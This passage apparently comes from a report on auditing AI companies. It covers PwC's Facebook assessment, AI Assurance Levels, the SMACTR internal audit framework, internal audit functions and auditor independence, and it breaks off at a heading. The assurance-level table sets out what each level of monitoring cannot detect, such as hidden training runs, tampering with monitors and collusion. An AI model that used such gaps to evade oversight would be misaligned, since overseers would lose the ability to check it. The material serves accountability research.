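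PwC's opinion was of little use to anyone who wanted to know whether Facebook was protecting people's data. Either Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica and PwC did not think the episode serious enough to change its conclusion, or Facebook didn't tell PwC and PwC's procedures missed a problem that people inside the company already knew about. The affair doesn't prove that the opinion was false by the criteria PwC used. An opinion on controls covers whether procedures are working, and procedures can work as described without preventing harm they weren't designed to stop. PwC may also have done different tests in 2017 from those in 2013.

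PwC could have tested the outcome more directly by picking a sample of apps, tracing what data each had received, and asking the developers to confirm where it was now. Some developers would have lied or refused to answer. A refusal would still have been informative, and PwC would have learned how much data was leaving Facebook with no way to get it back.

### Rules that limit reliance on managers

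After the Cambridge Analytica affair, the FTC investigated Facebook again, and in July 2019 it announced a new settlement with a $5 billion penalty. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. Under the new order, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook's management.

The FTC also has to approve the assessor. The assessor's first report under the new order covered six months, and Facebook announced in 2021 that it had submitted the report to the FTC. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for products says that the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy, but this is the auditee's own assertion.

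California has adopted a similar limit. Regulations from its privacy agency, in force since 1 January 2026, require annual cybersecurity audits of businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant security risk. An auditor may not base any finding primarily on assertions or attestations by the business's management, and must rely mainly on specific evidence, such as documents, samples, tests and interviews. The first reports, from the largest businesses, aren't due until April 2028, so it is too early to know how auditors will apply the rule. The audits cover a company's security, so an AI company could pass one while selling a model that gives dangerous advice.

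The word "primarily" makes both rules stricter than a ban on relying on inquiry alone. An auditor who conducted forty interviews and one token test would comply with such a ban, but would struggle to argue that the findings rested mainly on the test. But "primarily" has no obvious threshold. California also counts interviews as evidence, even though a manager can make the same unsupported claim in an interview as in a letter. PwC could have argued in 2013 that it had complied, because it had also observed procedures and inspected documents.

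Even when rules limit the use of managers' assertions as evidence, managers can still write the audit criteria, which was at least as big a problem at Facebook. An auditor can test a model thoroughly, ignore everything the managers say, and still produce a reassuring report because the criteria are weak. The 2019 order addressed part of this problem by giving Facebook specific duties to oversee outside apps.

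### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose are the most detailed scale of how much an AI auditor relies on the company. At each higher level, auditors see more, check more for themselves and examine more of the company. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their dates for the two upper levels assume that companies and funders start investing soon.

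| Level | Access | Main methods | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written representations; some internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
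| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some of the inner workings of key models; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence; practice that departs from policy; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
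| AAL-3, high: several years | Everything about all models; all relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; accounting for computing use; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
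| AAL-4, very high: continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits to facilities | Several separate audit teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

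An AAL-1 auditor can query the model, switch off its safety filters, and often read the reasoning it writes before it answers. For most other things, including how the company trained the model and what else it is running, the auditor relies on what the company says. In a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor reports finding no evidence during a three-week evaluation that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A hospital could learn something from that, but much less about whether the company follows its own safety procedures, and the conclusion would go out of date quickly as the company changed its product.

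Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. If an AAL-1 auditor accepts a signed statement about training where a test was both necessary and possible, the statement has replaced the test, which AS 2805 does not allow. A careful report would separate what the auditor tested from what the company stated.

At AAL-2, auditors use the company's documents to plan and speed up their work, but base their conclusions primarily on direct evidence. The FTC and California have set a similar limit. In the case of the 970 refusals, an AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models, which should reveal that the company tested an old version. An AAL-1 auditor might test the version the company supplied and never learn that customers were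 using another.

The amount of work doesn't determine the level. PwC's fifteen weeks at Facebook and 65 meetings would fit comfortably within AAL-2 for time and interviews, but its account of its method doesn't include the step in which the auditor repeats the company's tests and compares the results.

At AAL-2, auditors still take a good deal on trust, assuming that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The first assumption is safer if the auditor chooses the sample at random. AS 1105 does not let an auditor who picks out particular items, such as the most suspicious ones, project the results onto everything else. The second assumption is harder to check, because a company that wanted to hide a dangerous model could leave it off the list of systems from which the auditor draws the sample.

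AAL-3 auditors try to detect hidden training runs by accounting for the company's computing power. Training a large model takes so much of it that a hidden run should leave a gap between the computing time available and the work the company has declared. Analytical procedures use the same reasoning, but here the auditor would need trustworthy records of what thousands of chips were doing. Auditors at this level still assume that their monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

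AAL-4 is meant for cases where even those assumptions are too generous, such as an agreement between the United States and China that each side suspects the other of breaking. Auditors might take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, and AAL-3 at least very difficult. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier.

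They count METR's review of Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 audits to become practical by mid-2026 if auditors standardised their methods and found ways to protect trade secrets. That date has passed, but even if AAL-2 audits are now practical, a given audit may not meet that level. Readers have to compare what the auditor did with the level's requirements.

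METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report fell well short of AAL-2 because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the text. METR's review of the section on automated AI research came closer because it drew on extensive non-public data. To qualify as AAL-2, it would also have needed months of work, interviews across several departments, and a repeat of some of Anthropic's own measurements.

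## Internal audit of AI: the SMACTR framework and its limits

A company's own employees could do most of the work that AAL-2 requires without negotiating for access. They can read the test logs, question the engineers and query versions of the model that are never released. Raji and colleagues designed their 2020 framework to use this access and the chance to act before launch. They call this kind of audit "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they think the slowness is useful where a mistake could do serious harm.

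SMACTR auditors also check a system against its maker's ethical commitments, which ordinary quality assurance leaves out. An AI system can pass every engineering test and still break those commitments, just as a power plant can produce electricity reliably for years while polluting a river. By 2020 at least 63 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, on matters such as fairness and human control. Raji and colleagues admit that critics found such principles vague and hard to enforce, but propose using them as a guide until better standards exist.

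### What the framework borrows from other industries

SMACTR takes three tools from aviation. Designers of critical aircraft systems aim for no more than one failure in a billion hours of use, and commercial airlines had about one accident per two million flights when Raji and colleagues were writing. The first tool is the checklist, preferably with open questions that make engineers describe how the team assessed a risk instead of just ticking a box. The second is traceability, which means linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. This is harder in AI, where engineers often can't establish where a large dataset came from or what the numbers inside a trained model mean. The third is failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic search for ways a product could go wrong.

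The framework takes from medical devices the idea that auditors should judge a product by its intended use. US law requires device makers to follow documented "design controls", whose strictness depends on what the device is for. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. Similarly, an algorithm that finds cats in photographs might need little scrutiny, but it would need more if someone used it to find tumours. Device makers must also keep a design history file, which records how they designed, reviewed, tested and changed the product, and update a risk assessment as they learn of new hazards.

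AI auditing can borrow from finance the role of an internal auditor with free access to people and records across the company. But it should avoid an early mistake of financial auditors, who kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer" when companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s. Companies built controls more thoroughly into their accounting systems only after a major fraud scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. An auditor who reads an AI company's policies but never queries its models is making the same mistake as those early auditors.

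Engineers in these industries write down detailed requirements and test the product against them, an advantage that AI companies mostly lack. AI teams tend to revise a model quickly and repeatedly, and may never write down its requirements, so an auditor can find that half the expected documents don't exist.

### The five stages

SMACTR stands for Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An "artifact" here is a document that someone produces during development or the audit.

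| Stage | What goes in | What people do | What comes out, and who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements or project proposal; a statement of the principles that apply (both from the product and engineering teams) | Auditors review the purpose, the intended uses and similar systems, and barely touch the system itself | Ethical review and social impact assessment (auditors) |
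| Mapping | Existing records of the product and its earlier versions; interviews with staff | Auditors work out who made which decisions and begin the failure analysis | Map of the people involved, overview of the system, interview findings and first list of failures (auditors lead, engineers supply technical information) |
| Artifact Collection | Documents from the development process | Auditors check what exists and ask for what is missing | Audit checklist (auditors); model cards and datasheets (ideally the product team) |
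| Testing | The system, its documents and the list of failures | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results and ethical risk chart (auditors) |
| Reflection | Test results and the principles from the first stage | Auditors compare the two and discuss remedies with engineers | Remediation plan (both teams); design history file (documents from both teams); summary report (auditors) |

### The smile detector

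Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with Company X, an invented consultancy that builds AI for clients. The company's five principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

In Scoping, the auditors ask what the booth is for and whom it could affect. Their ethical review compares the plan with Company X's principles. Raji and colleagues want this review to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions that all the engineers share. The social impact assessment lists the ways the product could change people's lives and rates how severe the harm could be. For a photo booth, the auditors expect few harms worse than annoying or excluding customers.

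In Mapping, the auditors interview people across the project building the detector, because choices that each look sensible to the person making them can combine into a failure nobody intended. The auditors also ask what the team's measurements leave out. For example, the engineers may have measured overall accuracy even though nobody has decided whether it is worse to miss a smile or to photograph someone who isn't smiling.

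The auditors also start the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), a presentation from the engineering association SAE International, explains the version that engineers designed for car manufacturing. A team goes through a process step by step and rates each possible failure for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detectability (how easily someone would notice it). In a common scoring method, the team gives each a rating from 1 to 10, with higher detectability scores for failures that are harder to notice, and multiplies the three ratings.

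Suppose the booth sometimes takes the picture too early. The team might rate this failure 3 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 2 for detectability, because customers will see the bad photograph and complain. Multiplying the ratings gives 42. Suppose the booth also fails to recognise the smiles of some autistic customers. The team might rate this 4 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, because those customers may walk away without complaining. The product is 180, so the team should deal with this failure first.

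The paper's auditors do identify this second kind of failure. They expect the detector to work less well for autistic people, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and people who want a serious portrait. But their later risk chart combines only likelihood and severity. With the scores above, the two failures would score almost equally (21 and 20), even though the second could go unnoticed for years.

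In Artifact Collection, the auditors look for two documents in particular. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how it was collected, whether it contains information about people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended use, its developers' assumptions and its performance for different groups of people. The booth's model card includes a warning that someone could misuse the detector to judge whether people are happy, although a smile is poor evidence of happiness.

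The datasheet covers CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 face images with labels such as "smiling", which Company X uses to build the detector. Women make up 58.1% of the images and men 42%, which Raji and colleagues consider fairly balanced. Age is more skewed, with 77.8% of the faces aged 45 or under. They report that 14.2% of the faces have lighter skin and 85.8% have darker skin.

The last two figures are reversed. Raji and colleagues took them from *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), which lists CelebA as 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. Six of the eight face datasets it compares are more than 80% lighter, although the datasets use different methods to classify skin. A team that relied on the reversed figures would collect more light-skinned faces, because one of the remedies later in the example is to add photographs of under-represented groups. An auditor could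 catch the error in minutes by looking up the original figures, but would miss it by only checking that a datasheet existed.

In Testing, the auditors use the FMEA to choose inputs that are likely to make the detector fail. They might compare pairs of photographs that differ in a single feature. In the paper's example, they conclude that two of Company X's principles are at risk, because the booth handles images of faces, which are sensitive biometric data, and the detector works less well for some under-represented groups. The paper gives no error rates because the booth is imaginary.

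In the Reflection stage, the auditors and engineers write a plan to fix the problems. They could retrain the model on more varied faces and treat a smile as a flattering pose instead of a sign of emotion. They could also leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and tell customers how the company stores their images. Once the team has made these changes, Company X could approve the booth with some confidence.

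The auditors then collect the documents from every stage in an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the one for medical devices. A later reader should be able to reconstruct the main decisions from it and see why Company X thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The auditors' summary report is a condensed version of this file.

### A project the audit might stop

Company X's other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, similar to tools that some public agencies have used. The audit stages are the same, but failures would be far worse. Too many false alarms could overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Weighing these two errors is a value judgment that no accuracy figure can settle.

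The auditors test this tool on a varied set of user profiles. They change details that correlate with race or socioeconomic status to see whether the model treats either as a sign of danger. The tool also uses data about children, which raises more serious privacy concerns than photo booth pictures do.

Company X can't make this tool safe by adding an off switch. Raji and colleagues think the company might have to pause or cancel the project, depending partly on whether its engineers can carry out the remediation plan. Auditing before launch is most valuable in cases like this. Outside researchers could measure the tool's error rates once it was in use, but by then some families would have been through the process.

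SMACTR does not let the auditors stop the project. They present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team, and the leaders decide. Raji and colleagues also let each company choose which systems to audit, and they allow a lighter version of the process. A manager who expected bad news about the screening tool could ask for the lighter version, or for no audit at all.

### How much a SMACTR audit can establish

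Both of the paper's cases are hypothetical, so they don't show how many serious problems a SMACTR team would find, or whether it would catch more than a company's engineers already do. A worked example for the photo booth accompanies the paper and includes templates for most of the documents, so a company can see what its auditors would write. The example omits experimental results, interview transcripts, the design history file and the summary report.

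Internal auditors probably still have a fairly high chance of detecting problems, because they have access to the data and the model, can ask an engineer why the team rejected an alternative, and may know about parts of the company that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. For eleven months, for example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its contractors' conversations. An employee with a list of every route by which people reached the models would have had a decent chance of noticing, if someone had assigned that employee to check.

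The criteria are a weaker part of the framework. Suppose the smile detector misses 3% of smiles on lighter faces and 9% on darker ones. The auditors can report the difference, but a principle of "fairness" sets no limit on how large it may be. Raji and colleagues recognise that engineers will ask how close to equal is close enough, and they suggest that ethics could adopt thresholds of tolerable risk, as safety engineering has, but they don't propose one. If Company X chooses the threshold after seeing the results, it can choose 6 percentage points and pass. The auditors could prevent this by getting the product team to commit to a figure during Scoping, before testing begins.

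Even if the threshold were precise, the company would still have set it. PwC, an outside firm, judged Facebook's privacy programme against assertions that Facebook's managers had written. Employees are in a worse position than an outside firm to tell their managers that the company's principles are inadequate.

Documents written retrospectively also weaken the evidence. If a datasheet or design record is missing, Raji and colleagues allow the auditors to make the product team write it, or to write it themselves. This is sensible for a company that wants to understand its own product, but a record that an auditor writes in June, from what engineers remember, can't show what the team knew in January. The auditor will also be inclined to trust their own record when reviewing the file. A careful audit team would date every late document, name its author, and report the original gap as a finding.

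The remediation plan creates a similar difficulty over a longer period, because auditors who help engineers design a fix in one audit may have to judge in the next whether it worked.

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit. They warn that an audit could turn into reputation management, and ask auditors to watch for their own biases and the organisation's. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't protect an auditor whose manager dislikes the findings. They also note that internal audits have helped control risk in fields such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where they are only one part of a wider system of checks.

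The same internal audit can also be strong evidence for one reader and almost no evidence for another. Suppose a team finds 90% of serious problems, raises no false alarms and tells the board everything. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 10 for the board, and raises its confidence that the model is safe from, say, 87.0% to 98.5%. If the company tells the hospital about only one in ten of the problems the team finds, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for the hospital, and raises its confidence from 87.0% to 88.0%.

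### A reporting line to the board

The calculation assumes that the auditors can reach the board, which SMACTR does not guarantee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two senses of "internal audit". Loosely, it means any audit by insiders, including a SMACTR audit of a single product. In corporate governance, it means a permanent team that evaluates whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

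The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, sets the rules for such teams. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* contain 15 principles for both individual auditors and the team. The current edition took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Risk & Compliance's *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025). Under these standards, the head of the team (the chief audit executive) reports directly to the board without interference from senior management, and can speak to the board without managers present.

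The IIA's previous standards distinguished independence from objectivity, which people often confuse, and *Standards Update Mapping new to old* traces the previous wording on independence to two of the new principles. Independence is freedom from conditions that would threaten auditors' ability to do their work without bias, while objectivity is an unbiased state of mind. If the head of product decides a fair-minded auditor's bonus, that auditor is objective but not independent. Raji and colleagues ask mainly for objectivity, whereas a reporting line to the board is meant to secure independence.

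Even when internal auditors report to the board, they are independent only of management. They still work for the company, and its directors may want a launch to go ahead as much as its managers do. Reporting to the board also protects auditors less if the chief executive dominates the board.

Schuett argues that the developers of the most capable AI models need an internal audit team of this kind. The proposal relies on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. Teams that build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for managing its risks. Specialists in areas such as compliance or security form the second line, which helps and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line and take no part in running the business.

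Most board members work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer might report that a new model is low-risk, and the chief audit executive would tell the board whether the method behind that conclusion was sound.

Schuett proposes that internal auditors at AI companies question how developers choose their safety tests, challenge overly favourable readings of the results, and check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall behind their models' capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who decide whether the safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to conclude that they are. Auditors could sit in on the relevant meetings, interview those involved and read the documents. Employees who feared retaliation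 could bring their concerns to the auditors, who could take them to the board without making dangerous information public.

Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks of internal auditing. Audits can delay releases, and staff may resist people who look for flaws in their work. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both AI and internal auditing. For these reasons, Schuett also wants outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

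Schuett also suggests that the first developer to set up an internal audit team would get most of the good publicity. This might persuade a company to set one up, but a company that mainly wants the publicity has little need for the team to find anything. Schuett acknowledges that companies may care more about being seen to have an audit than about its substance.

### From proposal to practice

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible subjects of an audit into the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and the company's decision-making.

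Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss what is happening in the software. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited in 2017. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but their results go out of date fastest as users find new ways around the model's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues therefore see the most value in combining all three kinds of audit.

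Annual audits may also be too infrequent for AI. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so three releases could pass between annual audits. They suggest keeping the annual cycle for slow-moving matters such as board oversight and adding quick reviews when something unexpected happens. A quick review can provide limited assurance in six to eight weeks.

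A company also has to decide whom to hire as auditors. Its own engineers understand the technology best, but they shouldn't audit controls they recently helped to design, so Gomez and colleagues mention a cooling-off period for anyone who moves from a technical team to the audit team. They favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The company could then keep its most sensitive material from the specialists, but this would limit what they could verify.

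Schuett found that, on the public evidence available by 2024, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit team in the corporate sense. Some had teams that did part of the work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, for example, was tasked with showing how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. This is close to SMACTR's testing stage, but it doesn't cover the whole company's risk management.

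In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence of assurance that covered a whole company's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. Companies had mostly commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certificates.

By then, European rules had given companies a reason to go further. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, a company must make someone responsible for assuring its board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages the most serious risks adequately. An internal audit team would be an obvious choice, but the code lets each company decide who provides the assurance and how.

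OpenAI, for example, is setting up such a team. Its undated job advertisement *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* describes a mission to build internal audit "from the ground up" and lists technology, cybersecurity, finance, compliance, operations and data among the risks the team will assess. Two more undated OpenAI advertisements, *Operations and Compliance Audit Leader* and *Finance and Operations Audit Leader*, mention reporting to executive management, regulators and the board.

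These advertisements are good evidence that OpenAI wants an internal audit team with some contact with its board, but much weaker evidence that the team would audit AI safety. None of the six listed areas is model safety, although "technology" could include it. OpenAI advertises the cybersecurity role under its finance department, but that placement may only reflect where internal auditors have traditionally worked. It is also unclear from the advertisements whether the head of the team can overrule managers on what to audit.

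OpenAI also has a separate Finance Risk Management team. According to OpenAI's *Manager IT Risk and Controls*, part of that team designs and runs the controls that keep the company's financial reporting accurate. In the Three Lines Model, internal auditors check this work rather than do it themselves.

People outside the company would struggle to use even an excellent internal audit. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the field in *Who Audits the Auditors?* and concluded that claims to have audited an AI system are difficult to verify, whoever did the audit, because people don't clearly understand what auditors do and there are no widely used standards. They add that such claims could make harm worse. If a company told a hospital that its internal auditors had approved a model, the hospital would have another assertion from the company being audited.

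Brundage and colleagues give further reasons why companies' self-assessments are not enough. Employees who work closely together can slip into groupthink, keeping their doubts to themselves and explaining away warnings. Safety teams may also face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Having internal auditors report to the board could relieve some of this pressure, but it would do less about groupthink if the auditors came from the same teams and shared the same assumptions. Internal auditors also see only one company, whereas an outside auditor with several clients can notice that a rival has already found and fixed the same fault.

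Outside auditors can now sometimes examine a system before its release too, but only if the company lets them in early enough. In 2020, this early access was one of the main advantages of internal audit. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

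## What makes an auditor independent

An outside auditor does not answer to the company's managers but may still depend on the company. The audit firm may want next year's contract, its lead tester may own shares in the company, or the company may be able to cut off access to the model at any time. The hospital can't learn any of this from the word "independent" on a report's cover. It has to identify the conditions that independence requires and check whether the auditor meets each one.

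Accountants call an auditor's objectivity "independence in fact". Nobody else can observe it, so rules mostly deal with "independence in appearance", the absence of circumstances that would make a sensible outsider doubt the auditor. An auditor who owns shares in a company may judge it fairly, but readers can't confirm that. If a rule prevents auditors from owning the shares, readers don't have to guess whether owning them influenced the audit.

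### Planning, investigating and reporting

In *The Philosophy of Auditing* (1961), the accounting scholars Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf divided an auditor's independence into three parts, one for each stage of the work. Independence in planning, which they called "programming", means the auditor decides what to examine and how, and managers can't remove parts of the plan. Independence in investigating means the auditor has free access to records and staff and decides which evidence is acceptable. Independence in reporting means the auditor states the findings plainly. Mautz and Sharaf were wary of vague wording, and of auditors who raise a serious matter informally and then leave it out of the report.

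Interference with the plan or the investigation lowers the detection chance d, and interference with the report lowers the reporting chance r. A company can cooperate fully at two of these stages and still defeat the audit at the third. Suppose an AI company gives the auditor all its chatbot records and lets the auditor publish the full findings, but keeps its coding agent out of the plan because the product is "still in beta". The report will be frank and well researched, but a hospital that later buys the coding agent will learn nothing about it from the audit.

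### Six conditions a reader can check

The most familiar condition is that the auditor has no stake in the company being audited. Suppose a tester owns $200,000 of shares in the AI company whose new model they are examining. Reporting a failure could delay the launch and cost the tester money, so the shares lower r. They can also lower d. If the tester has found no failure after two weeks, they have a reason not to test for a third week, because finding one could cost them money.

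A stake in a rival has the opposite effect. An auditor who would profit from the company's delay may report a borderline result as a serious failure, which raises the false alarm rate f and makes adverse reports less informative. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that AI companies in the United States and China could review each other's models. These reviewers would know where to look, so d might be high. But they could have a reason to exaggerate a competitor's failures, or they might go easy on each other and expect the same in return.

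Auditors should also not review their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps an AI developer design its safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Reporting a flaw would mean admitting a mistake, so r falls. It is easier to overlook that d falls too. If the firm designed a filter on the assumption that everyone reaches the model through the public product, it will probably test the filter only there. It would then miss a gap like the one at Anthropic, whose bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations.

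Past and future jobs with the audited company create a similar problem. A former employee may have to judge a decision they helped to make, and a prospective employee has a more immediate reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator whom the company offers a job in the middle of the evaluation, at four times the salary plus shares. The evaluator worries about losing the job and any future invitation to evaluate if the report is unflattering. The professional code for US accountants requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to tell the audit firm and leave the audit. An AI evaluation group could adopt the same rule without waiting for a law.

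Control over scope and methods mainly affects d. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment. A company might allow four days of manual testing, forbid automated attack tools, and then truthfully announce that outside experts had found no way past its safeguards. Some negotiation is unavoidable, because no auditor can test everything and companies have real secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measurements and criteria and to widen the scope when they find something suspicious. At a minimum, the audit report should list what the auditor asked for and the company refused.

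An auditor needs freedom to publish, and the timing of a report matters as much as its content. If a contract lets the company hold back the report until 90 days after launch, a hospital that signs up on launch day has no chance of seeing the findings before it commits. A company should be able to correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. A veto over publication weakens the audit as evidence even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether unwelcome reports have been blocked. An auditor who knows about the veto may also soften the draft to get it approved.

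The last condition is protection from dismissal or loss of access. A US public company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting. The former auditor then files a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's statement. An AI company that stops inviting a critical evaluator usually doesn't have to tell anyone. Refusing payment doesn't solve this. METR takes no funding from the leading AI developers, according to Curi, but it needs their consent to see unpublished models and documents. An evaluator whose reputation and research depend on that access puts both at risk by writing a harsh report. If the company replaces it with a less thorough evaluator, d falls as well.

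### Auditors that share the company's technology

Auditors increasingly use AI models to read logs and look for faults, which creates a dependence that accountants never had to consider. If the auditor's model comes from the same family as the one under audit, the two may have the same blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a correlation, ρ (rho), between the faults that the company's system misses and those that the auditor misses. It is 0 if the two miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. If each misses a share p of all faults, then:

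share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose the company and the auditor each miss 30% of faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, 9% of faults get past both. The auditor therefore catches 21 of every 30 faults the company missed, and that share, d, is 0.7. If ρ is 0.5, 19.5% of faults get past both, and the auditor catches only 10.5 of every 30. This halves d to 0.35, even though the auditor is just as skilled.

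Adding more auditors of the same kind does little good. By a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander take from survey sampling, n auditors whose misses have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges. Removing the shared technology helps but doesn't eliminate the correlation. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict, partly because the same inputs were hard for everyone.

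Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the auditee, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. A firm with no financial ties to an AI company would still get a low grade if it used the company's own model to review the company's logs.

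The scale for control runs from self-review to an auditor whom someone other than the auditee appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall just below the top, because a separate organisation does the work but the auditee pays for it. METR is hard to place on this scale because it takes no money from the leading developers but has no right of access. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an audit with a high grade still gives readers only "well-attested irrelevance" if it is badly designed.

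### What changed after Enron

The modern US rules on auditor independence owe much to the collapse of Enron, an energy trading company. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits by more than $500 million. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and one of them wrote that the fees could reach $100 million a year.

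Andersen failed several of the six conditions. It had done much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer and many of its finance staff had come from Andersen. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained. Because Bass had detected a problem, the case is a fairly clear example of a low r, the chance that an auditor reports a problem it has detected.

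As investigators closed in, Andersen employees destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all of its staff.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors, who had largely policed themselves until then. The Act banned auditors of public companies from selling those clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. It required a committee of independent directors, instead of management, to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. It also made the lead audit partner step aside after five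 years, and imposed a one-year gap before a member of the audit team could become, for example, the client's chief financial officer.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) carried out much of this by amending its Rule 2-01. It had already tightened the rule in 2000, but dropped some of its proposed limits on consulting after the large accounting firms fought them. The rule has a general test and a list of specific bans. Under the general test, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor was not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". In applying the test, the SEC considers whether the auditor shares or opposes the client's interests, audits their own work, acts as management, or acts as the client's advocate.

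Researchers have disputed whether consulting fees compromised financial auditors. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that US companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign of manipulation. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that consulting fees made auditors less willing to warn that a financially troubled client might fail. Whatever the effect of fees, the ban on self-review has another justification, because an auditor who designed a system may overlook its faults.

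### How current texts define independence

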